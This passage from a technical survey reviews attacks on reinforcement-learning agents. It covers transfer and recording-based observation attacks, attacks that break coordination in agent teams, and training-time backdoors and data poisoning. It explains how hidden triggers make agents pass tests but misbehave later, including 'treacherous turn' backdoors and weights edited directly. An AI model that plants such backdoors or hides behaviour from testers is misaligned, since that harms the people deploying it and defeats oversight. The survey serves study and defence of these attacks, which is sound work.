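The test favored the attacker because even the cross-algorithm surrogates shared the victim's network architecture. Xiao and colleagues tested surrogates with both matching and different architectures in TORCS. In both cases, transferred attacks did less damage than attacks that queried the victim, either to estimate gradients or to train a surrogate to copy its Q-values.

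*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* compares several attacks in Breakout with and without access to the victim's weights. Without access, the attacker trains a substitute agent in the clean environment and computes every attack on it. The table gives the victim's average return over ten runs.

| Attack | DQN, with weights | DQN, with a substitute | PPO, with weights | PPO, with a substitute |
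|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 427 | 427 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 34 | 118 | 41 | 130 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | 66 | 100 |
| Generator trained by reinforcement learning (AdvRL-GAN) | 32 | 41 | 38 | 48 |
| The paper's transformer | 7 | 28 | 7 | 20 |

The fast gradient sign method left the DQN agent with 10% of its natural return when the attacker had the agent's weights, and 33% when it did not. The transformer weakened less, and with only a substitute it did more damage than the fast gradient sign method did with the victim's weights. The paper attributes the difference to gradient attacks fitting the substitute too closely and exploiting quirks that the victim does not share. Individual runs also varied more without the weights.

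The transformer's advantage came partly from its training data. In the paper's tests of data quality, each dataset contained 20,000 recorded episodes. An attacker can collect these episodes by playing against the substitute, so the victim's owner would see no unusual activity. But the attacker still needs access to the victim's environment, which may be impossible to get if the victim is a robot in a private factory.

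Fan and colleagues combine a surrogate with recordings of the victim's safe behaviour. One model learns from the recordings how unsafe an observation is, and another predicts the next observation from an action. The attacker links them to the surrogate through the chain rule:

effect of a perturbation on danger = (effect of the next observation on danger) × (effect of the action on the next observation) × (effect of the perturbation on the action).

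The attacker can compute all three terms on its own networks. Fan and colleagues discuss an earlier imitation-based method that can work without the victim's weights but still needs the victim to take part in training the attack.

### Learning from recordings alone

An eavesdropper may have no copy of the game to train in. Inkawhich and colleagues tested three stand-in networks, each suited to a different set of intercepted signals. All three sets include the victim's observations.

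- The "imitator" also sees actions, and learns to predict the victim's next action.
- The "assessor" also sees rewards, and learns to predict the victim's future return.
- The "psychic" sees nothing else, and learns to predict the next image.

The attacker computes a perturbation that increases the stand-in's error and adds it to the victim's input. Only the imitator has the same task as the victim, but Inkawhich and colleagues expected perturbations computed on the other stand-ins to transfer because those stand-ins rely on many of the same features as the victim. For example, a network has to find the ball and paddles to predict the next image in Pong.

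The experiments tested attacks on DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and compared the results with those from a surrogate trained in the game. Imitators were about as effective as the surrogate in every game. Assessors usually needed a larger budget, probably because exact returns are hard to predict. Psychics were generally weaker, but they roughly matched the others in Breakout, where all movement depends on the current state and the agent's action, so predicting the next image also means predicting the action. Several gradient steps worked little better than one, which again suggests that a closely fitted attack transfers poorly.

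Choosing when to attack is harder with recordings, because they show only what followed the actions the victim took. Inkawhich and colleagues used a version of the psychic to predict the next image after each possible action, and the assessor to rate each image. They attacked only when the ratings differed widely. This did more damage than attacking at random times, but less than attacks timed by a surrogate that had learned by trial and error which moments matter.

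Zhao and colleagues had much less success with the same kind of information. They recorded 500 episodes for each victim and trained a network to predict its next action. The network was right 97% of the time in Pong, 93% in CartPole and 86% in Space Invaders. In CartPole, perturbations made using the network changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size. But in all three games, they lowered the return by about the same amount as noise.

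The two studies used different victims. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small amounts of uniform noise badly disrupted ordinary agents, so they trained their victims with noise to ensure that any later failure came from the attack. Zhao and colleagues describe no such step. Their Pong agent collapsed under perturbations with an l2 norm of 0.8, which is about 0.01 per pixel when spread over one image. Kos and Song's Pong agent had tolerated noise of 0.02. If noise alone ruins an agent, a cleverer attack can do little more damage, so the result is stronger evidence about those agents than about the value of recordings. It is still a good reason to report the effect of noise beside that of every attack.

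Zhao and colleagues also point to a weakness that would remain even with noise-hardened victims. Recordings of a good player contain few mistakes, so once an attack pushes the victim into unfamiliar situations, the imitator has no examples of how the victim would respond, and its predictions get worse. The learned adversary does not have this problem because it keeps collecting data while the victim is failing.

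Recordings can also take a long time to collect. Inkawhich and colleagues trained on batches of 64 examples, went through each set of 100,000 examples 30 times, and stopped after 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration means one batch, they used about 53 sets, or 5.3 million observed steps.

With an imitator that predicts several steps ahead, an attacker can alter one image to change an action several steps later, which Zhao and colleagues call a "time-bomb" attack. Perturbations from a network trained on DQN recordings also affected agents trained with other algorithms. Success rates stayed above 70% for every agent and game only when ε exceeded 0.7, a change of more than 70% of the full brightness range. The attacker did not choose what the later action would be, and any early mistake can put the agent on a different path, where it would often act differently anyway.

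### Observations only, or nothing readable

An attacker can target the coordination within a team of agents without a model of any agent's policy. If two robots must reach the same object together, the attacker may only need to make them disagree about where it is. Andam and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their work, tested this idea in 22 environments: ten foraging games, six simulated warehouses and six StarCraft battles with up to 27 agents. In the most cooperative foraging games, agents can collect food only if they all act on it at once.

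Their Misalign attack reads observations but not actions or rewards. The attacker trains a network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from those of its teammates, o₋ᵢ. For n agents, the average error is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖².

A low error means the agents' observations agree. The attacker uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to find perturbations within ε that maximize L. Suppose two agents both see an object at position 4.0, and f has learned that their readings always match. With ε at 0.2, the attacker can report 3.8 to one and 4.2 to the other.

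The Hadamard attack cannot read anything, so it pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions. For four agents with four readings each, it could add ε times these rows:

| Agent | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two rows are perpendicular, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. Every entry uses the full budget. The construction works for sizes that are powers of two, so the attacker leaves any remaining readings unchanged. In a foraging game with 15 readings per agent, for example, the attacker changes only eight.

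Andam and colleagues compared both attacks with random noise, an imitation attack and a white-box attack. For the noise baseline, they used whichever of several kinds of noise did the most damage at each budget.

| Environments | Beside the imitation attack | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging (10) | Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat it in 6 | Hadamard consistently beat noise |
| Warehouse (6) | Both came close in all but one | Hadamard consistently beat noise |
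| StarCraft (6) | Misalign beat it at many budgets in 5 | Misalign came very close to the white-box attack in 2; Hadamard barely beat noise in 3 |

In large observation spaces, random signs already give nearly perpendicular perturbations, which may explain some of Hadamard's weaker results. The cosine of the angle between two random rows of d signs is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.26 for 15 readings and 0.06 for the 285 readings in the largest StarCraft battle. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hadamard also beat noise in warehouses with up to 351 readings.

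The comparison with imitation is informative because both attackers used 5,000 steps of recordings and similar recurrent networks. In a separate test, Misalign worked well with as few as 1,000 steps. But 5,000 steps is not much data for an imitator. Inkawhich and colleagues apparently used millions, so an attacker who records for longer might do better with imitation. The white-box attack was also relatively weak. It lowered the probability of each agent's best action one step at a time, without planning ahead or trying to coordinate its effects across the team.

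An attacker can also use Misalign to choose which agents to attack, picking those whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', on the assumption that the team relies on that shared information. In one foraging game with three agents, using this rule to choose two targets for Hadamard perturbations lowered the return by up to 58 percentage points more than choosing them at random. The average extra drop was 11.5 points in foraging and about 6 in the other environments. The combined attack loses Hadamard's main advantage because the attacker must read observations again.

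Both methods work only against cooperating agents, since an agent working alone has no teammates to disagree with. Misalign also became less effective in the foraging and warehouse tasks when each agent could see only its immediate surroundings, because the agents' observations then had less in common. An attack can waste a team's time and energy even if the team eventually finishes its task. Misalign made foraging episodes up to 286% longer, although that required a budget of 0.75.

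### Separating knowledge from computing

The table lists the level of access and the interaction each attack used. Effect sizes are not directly comparable between rows because the victims, tasks and budgets differ.

| What the attacker has | Interaction needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None for a one-step gradient attack | Breakout return falls from 356 to 34 |
| Victim's scores on chosen inputs | About 1,200 to 14,112 queries per image | More damage than transfer in TORCS (Xiao and colleagues) |
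| Victim to run, true states and rewards | Many training episodes with the victim | HalfCheetah return falls from 7,117 to −660 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Training environment | Enough play to train a substitute; none with the victim | Breakout return falls from 356 to 118 with a one-step attack, or 28 with a transformer |
| Recorded observations and actions | 500 episodes, or possibly millions of steps | From no better than noise (Zhao and colleagues) to as strong as a surrogate (Inkawhich and colleagues) |
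| Observations of one agent | Possibly millions of recorded steps | Usually weaker than imitation; similar in Breakout |
| Observations of a team | 1,000 to 5,000 recorded steps | Often as strong as imitation (Andam and colleagues) |
| Nothing readable | None | Beats noise in foraging and warehouses, but not reliably in StarCraft |

Most of these studies change both the attacker's knowledge and the amount of computing it does. On HalfCheetah, the maximal action difference attack had access to the agent's weights but did no training. The learned adversary had no access to the weights, but it trained for many episodes and its best result was selected from many settings. The gap between their returns, 1,836 and −660, therefore does not measure the value of knowing the weights.

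A fair comparison would use the same victims, the same kind and size of perturbation, and the same share of attacked steps. The attackers would also use the same optimisation method, plan equally far ahead, and try the same number of training settings. SEBA's evaluation separately reports environment steps during training, victim queries during training, and victim queries per step during the attack. This separation is useful because two attacks that make no queries while running can still need very different numbers of steps and queries during training.

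Some experiments already control partly for the attacker's knowledge. Huang and colleagues' transfer tests keep the attack and budget fixed and change only the network that supplies the gradient, although they leave out the effort of training the surrogate. The Breakout results make the same comparison for each attack in turn. A more direct test would train one planning attack twice against the same victim, with and without access to its gradients, and plot the victim's return against the number of training episodes. The horizontal distance between the two curves would show how many episodes of interaction the attacker saves by having the weights.

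## Experiments on poisoned training: hidden triggers in agents, datasets and released models

Reward poisoning without a trigger changes how the agent normally behaves, so its owner may notice. A backdoored agent misbehaves only when it observes the trigger, so it can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

### One small training run

Suppose the Pong agent trains for a million steps, and the attacker wants it to move down whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the screen. The attacker stamps the square on 250 observations, one in every 4,000. On half of them, the attacker forces the agent to move down and reports a reward of +1, and on the other half forces a different action and reports −1. The attacker leaves the remaining 999,750 steps alone, so the agent learns ordinary Pong from them.

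The attack needs the negative half because of how many agents learn. Actor-critic methods train a policy together with a value function, and they strengthen an action in proportion to its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the square always came with "down" and a reward of +1, the value function would learn V = 1 for stamped observations (ignoring later rewards). The advantage of moving down would then be 1 − 1 = 0, and the policy would stop changing. With both halves, V stays near 0, so "down" has an advantage of about +1 and the other actions about −1.

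*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) used this method on agents playing six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%, was enough to make agents choose the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was present.

In Breakout, the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. With the patch on screen, a normally trained agent lasted an average of 723 observations before losing a life, while the backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26. The ball comes back to the paddle roughly every 20 observations, so the backdoored agents typically missed it on one of its next returns. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 observations and the normal agent lasted 613.

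Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The strong attacker runs a training service and can override the agent's actions. The weak one supplies the environment, so it has to wait for the agent to choose an action and then report a reward of +1 or −1. Both attackers did about equally well in Breakout. An untargeted version of the attack, which rewarded random actions whenever the patch appeared, needed more poisoned observations, as did attacks with smaller patches.

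### Two aims that conflict

Let δ(s) be the observation s with the trigger added, π⁺ the backdoored policy and π a policy trained without interference. The attacker's two aims are to

- maximise the average of π⁺(target action | δ(s)) over all states, which is the attack success rate;
- minimise the average of |V(s) under π⁺ − V(s) under π| over all states, so that the natural return stays the same.

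The aims conflict because the agent learns to seek out the attacker's rewards. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, illustrate this with an agent that can reach a finish by a short path or by one with an extra step. Suppose the finish pays F, and the attacker stamps the trigger on a share β of states and pays c for the target action there. The extra step brings in βc on average, while discounting reduces the value of the finish by (1 − γ)F. The agent therefore prefers the longer path if

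βc > (1 − γ)F.

With c and F both equal to 1, β at 1% and γ at 0.995, the agent gains 0.01 and loses 0.005 by taking the detour, so it learns to delay even when no trigger is present. A lower poisoning rate reduces this distortion, but a larger reward from the attacker increases it again.

The timing of poisoning can also create a conflict between the backdoor and the agent's normal task. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stamped triggers from the start of training on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The attack success rate rose quickly, but the robot never learned to hop, and its natural return stayed near zero throughout.

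### Poisoning only the moments that count

Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, reduced the number of poisoned observations by choosing them more carefully. Their attacker first practises in a clean copy of the task to estimate its Q-values, then gives each state an attack value:

Q(s, best action) − Q(s, target action).

A state's attack value is the return the agent would lose by taking the target action there. The attacker adds the trigger to a state only if the agent's best action there is one the attacker has chosen to replace and the state's attack value is among the highest seen so far. The attacker uses the same rule to decide when to show the trigger after training.

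Cui and colleagues also tuned the trigger's appearance instead of using a plain patch. Each observation the network learns from moves its weights in some direction. The tuning makes the directions for stamped and clean observations as closely related as possible, so that ordinary training is less likely to erase the backdoor.

| Game | Poisoning rate | BadRL success | TrojDRL success | Return lost under BadRL | Test steps with trigger |
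|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 27% | 85% | 0.5% |
| Q\*bert | 0.002% | 100% | 35% | 76% | 1.0% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 16% | 76% | 4.9% |

Without the trigger, the agents earned 94–100% of a normal agent's return. Cui and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the training algorithm. But the attacker needs gradients from the victim's policy network to tune the trigger, which is close to white-box access during training.

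### What fixed rewards cannot guarantee

TrojDRL and BadRL give the agent a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other action, which can be too small to make the agent choose the target action. Suppose the target action ends the game with no further reward, while the other action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.99, those later rewards are worth 0.99/0.01 = 99. If c is 1, the agent gets 1 for the target action and −1 + 99 = 98 for the other action, so it chooses the other action.

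The attacker could raise c above 49.5, but a reward that large may distort the agent's ordinary behaviour, as in the two-path example. Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed c achieves both aims in every environment, though an attacker who knows a particular environment may still find a value that works there.

The proof concerns policies that are optimal for the poisoned environment, and a real network may not learn such a policy. BadRL poisons states where the target action reduces the expected return the most. A fixed reward for that action should be least effective in those states, yet the attack still reached a 100% success rate in four games. The trigger appeared on only two or three of every 100,000 steps, so the network may never have learned accurately how much the target action reduces the return.

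The SleeperNets attack adjusts the payment to the situation. The attacker waits until an episode has finished and adds up the rewards that followed each step, which gives an estimate of the future value V(s′). For a stamped step, the ideal reward is

(1 for the target action, 0 otherwise) − γV(s′).

In the example, refusing now gives a reward of −99 followed by future rewards worth 99, for a total of 0. The target action gives a reward of 1 and no future rewards, for a total of 1. The agent prefers the target action no matter how good the alternative was.

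Stamping also lowers the value of the starting state from 99 to 1, which would discourage the agent from going there. The attacker compensates by adding 0.99 × (99 − 1) = 97.02 to the reward on the previous step. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, every policy then has the same value in unstamped states as it had without the attack.

They tested the method on PPO agents in two Atari games, a racing game, a motorway simulator (Highway Merge), a simulated robotic car and a Bitcoin trading task. For a more direct comparison, they gave BadRL a hand-made trigger and did not let TrojDRL override actions.

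| Task | Poisoning limit | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

The SleeperNets agents kept at least 96.5% of the natural return. Each figure is an average of three training runs under the best of several settings. In Car Racing, for example, SleeperNets reached only 22–23% attack success when the attacker did not subtract the future value. The comparison also disadvantages BadRL, which targets selected states, because Rathbun and colleagues measured success with the trigger on every observation.

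They lowered the poisoning rate further by pausing the poisoning whenever the success rate was at 100% and resuming if it fell. This brought the poisoning rate down to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task. But to measure success during training, the attacker has to run the unfinished agent on stamped observations. This requires gray-box access to the network, although the attack itself doesn't use the weights.

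### Staying within the normal range of rewards

A reward of −99 stands out in an environment where rewards are normally between 0 and 1. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would remove most of the attacker's change. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) therefore restricts the attacker to rewards within the range the environment has already produced.

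In the same example, the target action can now earn at most 1, against 99 for the alternative. Forcing the agent to try the target action does not help the attacker, because the agent still experiences the bad outcome. The "inception" attack instead changes the record of what the agent did. The attacker finds a step where the agent chose the alternative, stamps the trigger on the stored observation, and relabels the action as the target. The agent then learns from a false record in which it saw the trigger, took the target action and then earned 99. With the reported reward of 1 added, the target action appears to be worth 100.

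To choose which steps to poison, the Q-Incept algorithm trains its own DQN on the victim's recorded play and favours steps where the action was much better or much worse than average. It relabels the good ones as the target action and gives them the highest reward seen so far. It gives the bad ones the lowest reward and keeps their original label unless the agent took the target action there, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to a low reward.

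The table gives success rates for PPO agents when all three attacks had to stay within the reward limits. CAGE-2 is a simulated computer network that the agent defends against intruders.

| Task | Target action | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% |
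| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% |

Relabelling accounted for most of the difference. Without it, Q-Incept's success rate stayed below 5% in CAGE-2. In Highway Merge, all rewards are positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. The target action also often causes a crash, which ends the episode and loses the agent all later rewards. Breakout is easy for every method because standing still for a few frames usually does no harm. A 100% success rate there is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate in Frogger, where one wrong move can end the game.

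Averages can also hide large differences between training runs. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Q-Incept's success rate in Pacman averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 46 points, so the attack probably worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others.

TrojDRL's results in Q\*bert vary widely with test conditions. It reached 99–100% in its original tests, 35% when Cui and colleagues limited the poisoning rate to 0.002%, and 98% in the SleeperNets comparison at 0.03%. With bounded rewards, it reached only 23% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. The studies also differ in training algorithms and triggers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one condition.

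### Backdoors that leave the rewards alone

Rathbun and colleagues' 2026 paper on untrusted simulators presents Daze, an attack in which the developer of a doctored simulator poisons an agent's training by controlling the dynamics, even without access to the rewards.

1. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator discards that action and returns the same observation without the trigger. The agent chooses again and play continues normally.
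3. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps, and marks the observations during that time.

Suppose the agent can expect a return of 10 if it plays normally, but 7 after a period of random actions. The target action leads to 10 and any other action leads to 7, so the agent learns to take the target action, even though every reward it receives is genuine. The target action is discarded during training, but after deployment the agent carries it out.

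Rathbun and colleagues prove that an agent that learns to play optimally in the doctored simulator will always obey the trigger and also perform the real task optimally. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy and that the trigger never occurs naturally.

For robots with continuous actions, the number of random steps grows with the action's distance from the target action. In the main tests, an action 0.5 away from the target led to four random steps. With the trigger on 1% of steps, Daze succeeded 92% of the time on HalfCheetah, 94% on Hopper and 99% on Reacher, with little or no loss of natural return. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that could change rewards succeeded at most 66% of the time. But Rathbun and colleagues had adapted both from methods for discrete actions, and they suggest that reward poisoning may need a different design for continuous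 control.

In four Atari games, Daze reached 98–100%, close to Q-Incept and SleeperNets, which had unrestricted access to the rewards. It also appeared to preserve the natural return better in three of the four games. That comparison is less certain, because Q-Incept's average returns exactly match figures that the *Adversarial Inception* paper reports for poisoning rates of 0.05–0.1%, while the newer comparison lists a rate of 0.3% for every attack.

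An attacker may need even less access if the victim trains alongside policies supplied by other people. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack that poisons the training data only through such a policy's legitimate interactions with the environment, and does not need access to the victim's weights, observations or rewards. With 3% of the data corrupted, which is more than most of the other attacks use, its success rate peaked above 90% and it cut the victim's return by 80%.

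### Choosing the trigger

Most of these experiments use triggers that are easy for a network to recognise. Rathbun and colleagues put a 6-by-6 checkerboard in the corner of game screens. In the trading task, they added an input that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, because altering a real price might have made the target action the right one. For Daze's simulated robots, they also added an artificial flag to the sensor readings. An attacker could not produce this flag by changing the robot's surroundings.

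The Safety Car trigger is closer to something a person could set up. It makes the car's distance sensors report four objects, one on each side, when the environment contains only one such object. But *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), in its work on a TurtleBot3, points out that an attacker can rarely control everything a real robot senses.

TooBadRL chooses the trigger systematically for agents whose input is a short list of numbers. The attacker waits until the agent's return stops improving, then uses Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among several contributors, to find which number most influences the agent's actions. A gradient search finds the value, within that number's permitted range, that makes the target action most likely. During the rest of training, the attacker inserts this value, sometimes forces the target action, and gives a large reward for that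 action.

Li and colleagues tested TooBadRL on nine control tasks with three training algorithms, adjusting how often the trigger appeared during training. The attack's average success rate was 94% for PPO, 78% for TRPO and 63% for A2C, while TrojDRL averaged 77% for PPO. TooBadRL did not always do better, and the PPO agents it poisoned kept only 79% of their normal performance in MountainCar and 82% in HalfCheetah.

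Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the network's structure, yet their gradient search has to differentiate through the victim's policy. The search also looks for a trigger value that already pushes an unpoisoned agent towards the target action, so part of the attack's success may come from an existing weakness rather than the backdoor. Showing the trigger to an unpoisoned agent, as Kiourti and colleagues did in Breakout, would separate the two effects.

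*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces SpecDRL, a backdoor attack that places the trigger in directions where changes to the observation have the least effect. It selects influential steps from finished episodes and adjusts the rewards so that the value function stays nearly consistent. It reached almost 100% success in 12 Atari games.

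A trigger can also be an event in the environment. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), which attacks agents in two-player competitive games, the trigger is a sequence of legal moves by the opponent. The same paper describes an earlier attack on a traffic-control agent, in which a malicious vehicle activates the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. With either trigger, the attacker needs no access to the victim's inputs after deployment. But the BACKDOORL attacker needs full control of training, and uses imitation learning to teach the victim both its normal play and a policy that loses quickly.

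Longer or more conditional behaviour seems harder to implant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US research programme whose evaluation team built its own backdoored agents for simple tasks without images. After some early successes, the team got mixed results with "treacherous turn" backdoors, in which an agent behaves well until circumstances favour doing otherwise, and with backdoors in groups of agents.

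### Poisoned datasets

Suppose the dataset for an offline Pong agent contains steps where the paddle moved down and missed the ball. The attacker stamps a square on some of those images and changes the reward to +1, but the recorded movement and the next image are genuine. Because the agent never plays during training, it cannot discover the mistake by moving down and losing a point.

*BAFFLE* (2022) applies this approach to offline reinforcement learning. Earlier attacks on online agents often assumed that the attacker could break into the environment or manipulate the training process, but *BAFFLE*'s attacker only has to get poisoned records into a dataset that the victim uses. Cui and colleagues note that poisoning one step of online training can change what the agent does next, and so the data it collects later, while the other records in a fixed dataset stay the same. This makes poisoning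 a fixed dataset easier to plan, but the attacker cannot see how the agent is learning and adjust.

A newer variant, *UBA-ORL* (2026), uses unlearning to activate a backdoor in an agent trained offline. Unlearning removes the influence of selected training data from a trained model. An agent might therefore behave safely when its owner first tests it, then become dangerous after unlearning that looks like routine maintenance.

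Behavioural cloning is simpler to poison in principle because it ignores rewards and trains the agent to copy recorded actions. With enough data and a flexible network, the cloned policy reproduces the frequencies of actions in the recordings. If 95 of every 100 stamped images are paired with "down", the agent learns to move down about 95% of the time when the stamp appears. The attacker can create this pairing by changing action labels. A subtler attacker could stamp only images where the player did move down, which leaves every label true. However, the network may then rely less on the stamp, because the position of the ball already explains the action.

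Decision Transformers and related models treat offline learning as sequence prediction, predicting the next action from a desired return and the recent history. Dai et al. (2026), in *TrojanTO*, implant backdoors in such models after their original training, using 0.3% of the trajectories. The attack filters the trajectories to preserve normal performance and alternates between two kinds of training to strengthen the link between the trigger and the target action. It worked on three model designs.

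### Editing a finished agent

An attacker who can change the weights file of a released agent may be able to plant a backdoor without any training data. Suppose that in a simplified network, one hidden unit reads a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, and the trigger is a checkerboard with five white pixels (value 1) and four black ones (value 0). The unit adds up the five pixels that should be white, subtracts the other four and then subtracts 4.5. The trigger gives 5 − 0 − 4.5 = 0.5, while an all-white patch gives 5 − 4 − 4.5 = −3.5 and an all-black one gives −4.5. If the unit passes on only positive values, it outputs zero unless the patch is very close to the trigger. A large weight from this unit to the score for "down" then makes the agent choose "down" when the trigger appears.

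The edit removes whatever that unit did before but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In a network with many units, the effect on the agent's return may be too small to notice.

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, present InfrectroRL, a backdoor attack that changes the weights of a trained agent directly and uses no training, validation or test data. In six Atari games, it performed about as well as the leading training-time attacks. It also evaded two backdoor defences.

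Their other attack, TrojanentRL, tampers with a component of the training software. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, this component is the rollout buffer, which holds the agent's recent experience before each update. Unlike an edit to the weights, the backdoor survives even if the owner discards the agent and trains a new one from scratch, because the compromised component implants it again.

### What the attacker must know and control

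| Attack | What the attacker uses | What the attacker changes | Victim's weights or gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weak version | Observations and actions during play | Observations and rewards | Not needed |
| BadRL, full version | The same, and a clean copy of the task | Observations, actions and rewards | Gradients, to tune the trigger |
| SleeperNets | Finished episodes | Observations and rewards | Not needed |
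| Q-Incept | Finished episodes | Observations, recorded actions and rewards | Not needed |
| TooBadRL | Observations, actions and the agent's progress | Observations, actions and rewards | Gradients, to tune the trigger |
| Daze | Actions sent to the simulator | Observations and dynamics | Not needed |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Ordinary interaction | The behaviour of a policy the victim trains with | Not needed |
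| BAFFLE | The dataset | Stored records | Not needed |
| TrojanTO | The trained model and some trajectories | The model | Weights |
| InfrectroRL | The trained model, with no data | The model | Weights |

Many training-time attackers therefore don't need the network's weights, but they do need write access to some part of the training pipeline. How much this requirement reduces the threat depends on the part. An intruder who can rewrite episodes in a training machine's memory could probably copy the network too, and so gains little from an attack that works without the weights. A simulator developer or dataset publisher may never see the victim's network, so they can attack only if the weights aren't needed.

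In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues argued that editing finished episodes requires the same access as tampering during play, because in both cases the attacker has already broken into the training machine. By 2026, they had changed their view and described the access needed to edit finished episodes as more invasive, because a simulator's developer does not have it.

The poisoning rate is a poor measure of how hard this access is to get. An attack that alters 0.0006% of observations still needs a program that stays in place and monitors training. The rate also leaves out some of the tampering. Daze's 1% counts steps with the trigger but not the random actions that follow when the agent ignores the trigger. Those actions affected about another 0.3% of steps in Hopper.

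Unless the agent encounters the trigger by chance, the attacker also needs a way to present the trigger after deployment. Adding a checkerboard to the corner of a game screen requires the same access to the network's input as adding perturbations computed against a trained agent. But the backdoor lets the attacker use one prepared pattern instead of computing a new perturbation for each frame.

Nearly all the success rates come from simulated tasks in which the experimenters chose the trigger, the target action and often the best attack settings. The attacked agents also tend to use plain training methods. *Angel or Demon* reports that earlier studies mostly left out plasticity interventions, which help a network keep learning late in training and have become standard in modern agents. A success rate measured on a plain agent may not hold for one trained with these interventions, so the paper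 tests 14,664 combinations of interventions and attack scenarios.

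## Tests on systems built by others: Go programs and other opponents

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers attacked agents they had trained themselves, so a poor training run could have made the attack look stronger than it was. An attacker can train an adversarial policy by playing against the victim many times, without changing the victim's inputs, rewards or training data. Researchers have therefore tried this attack on agents that other people built and released, including some that play far better than any human.

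### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that another team had trained to compete in pairs. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. In the sumo games, a robot wins if its opponent falls first. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

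The other team had trained its agents by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents. An idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, and in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit a player at equilibrium. Self-play should therefore make an agent hard to exploit.

The attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of the environment and doesn't need its weights. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary for winning and penalised it for losing or drawing. They trained it with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

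In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so facing an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to explain the victims' losses to trained adversaries in those games. The same opponents won 30–50% of games in some Kick and Defend matchups, so a win there is weaker evidence of a learned exploit.

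Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore won by controlling what the runner saw. This had the same effect as an observation perturbation, but the adversary used its own body to mislead the runner, whose sensors still worked and gave accurate readings.

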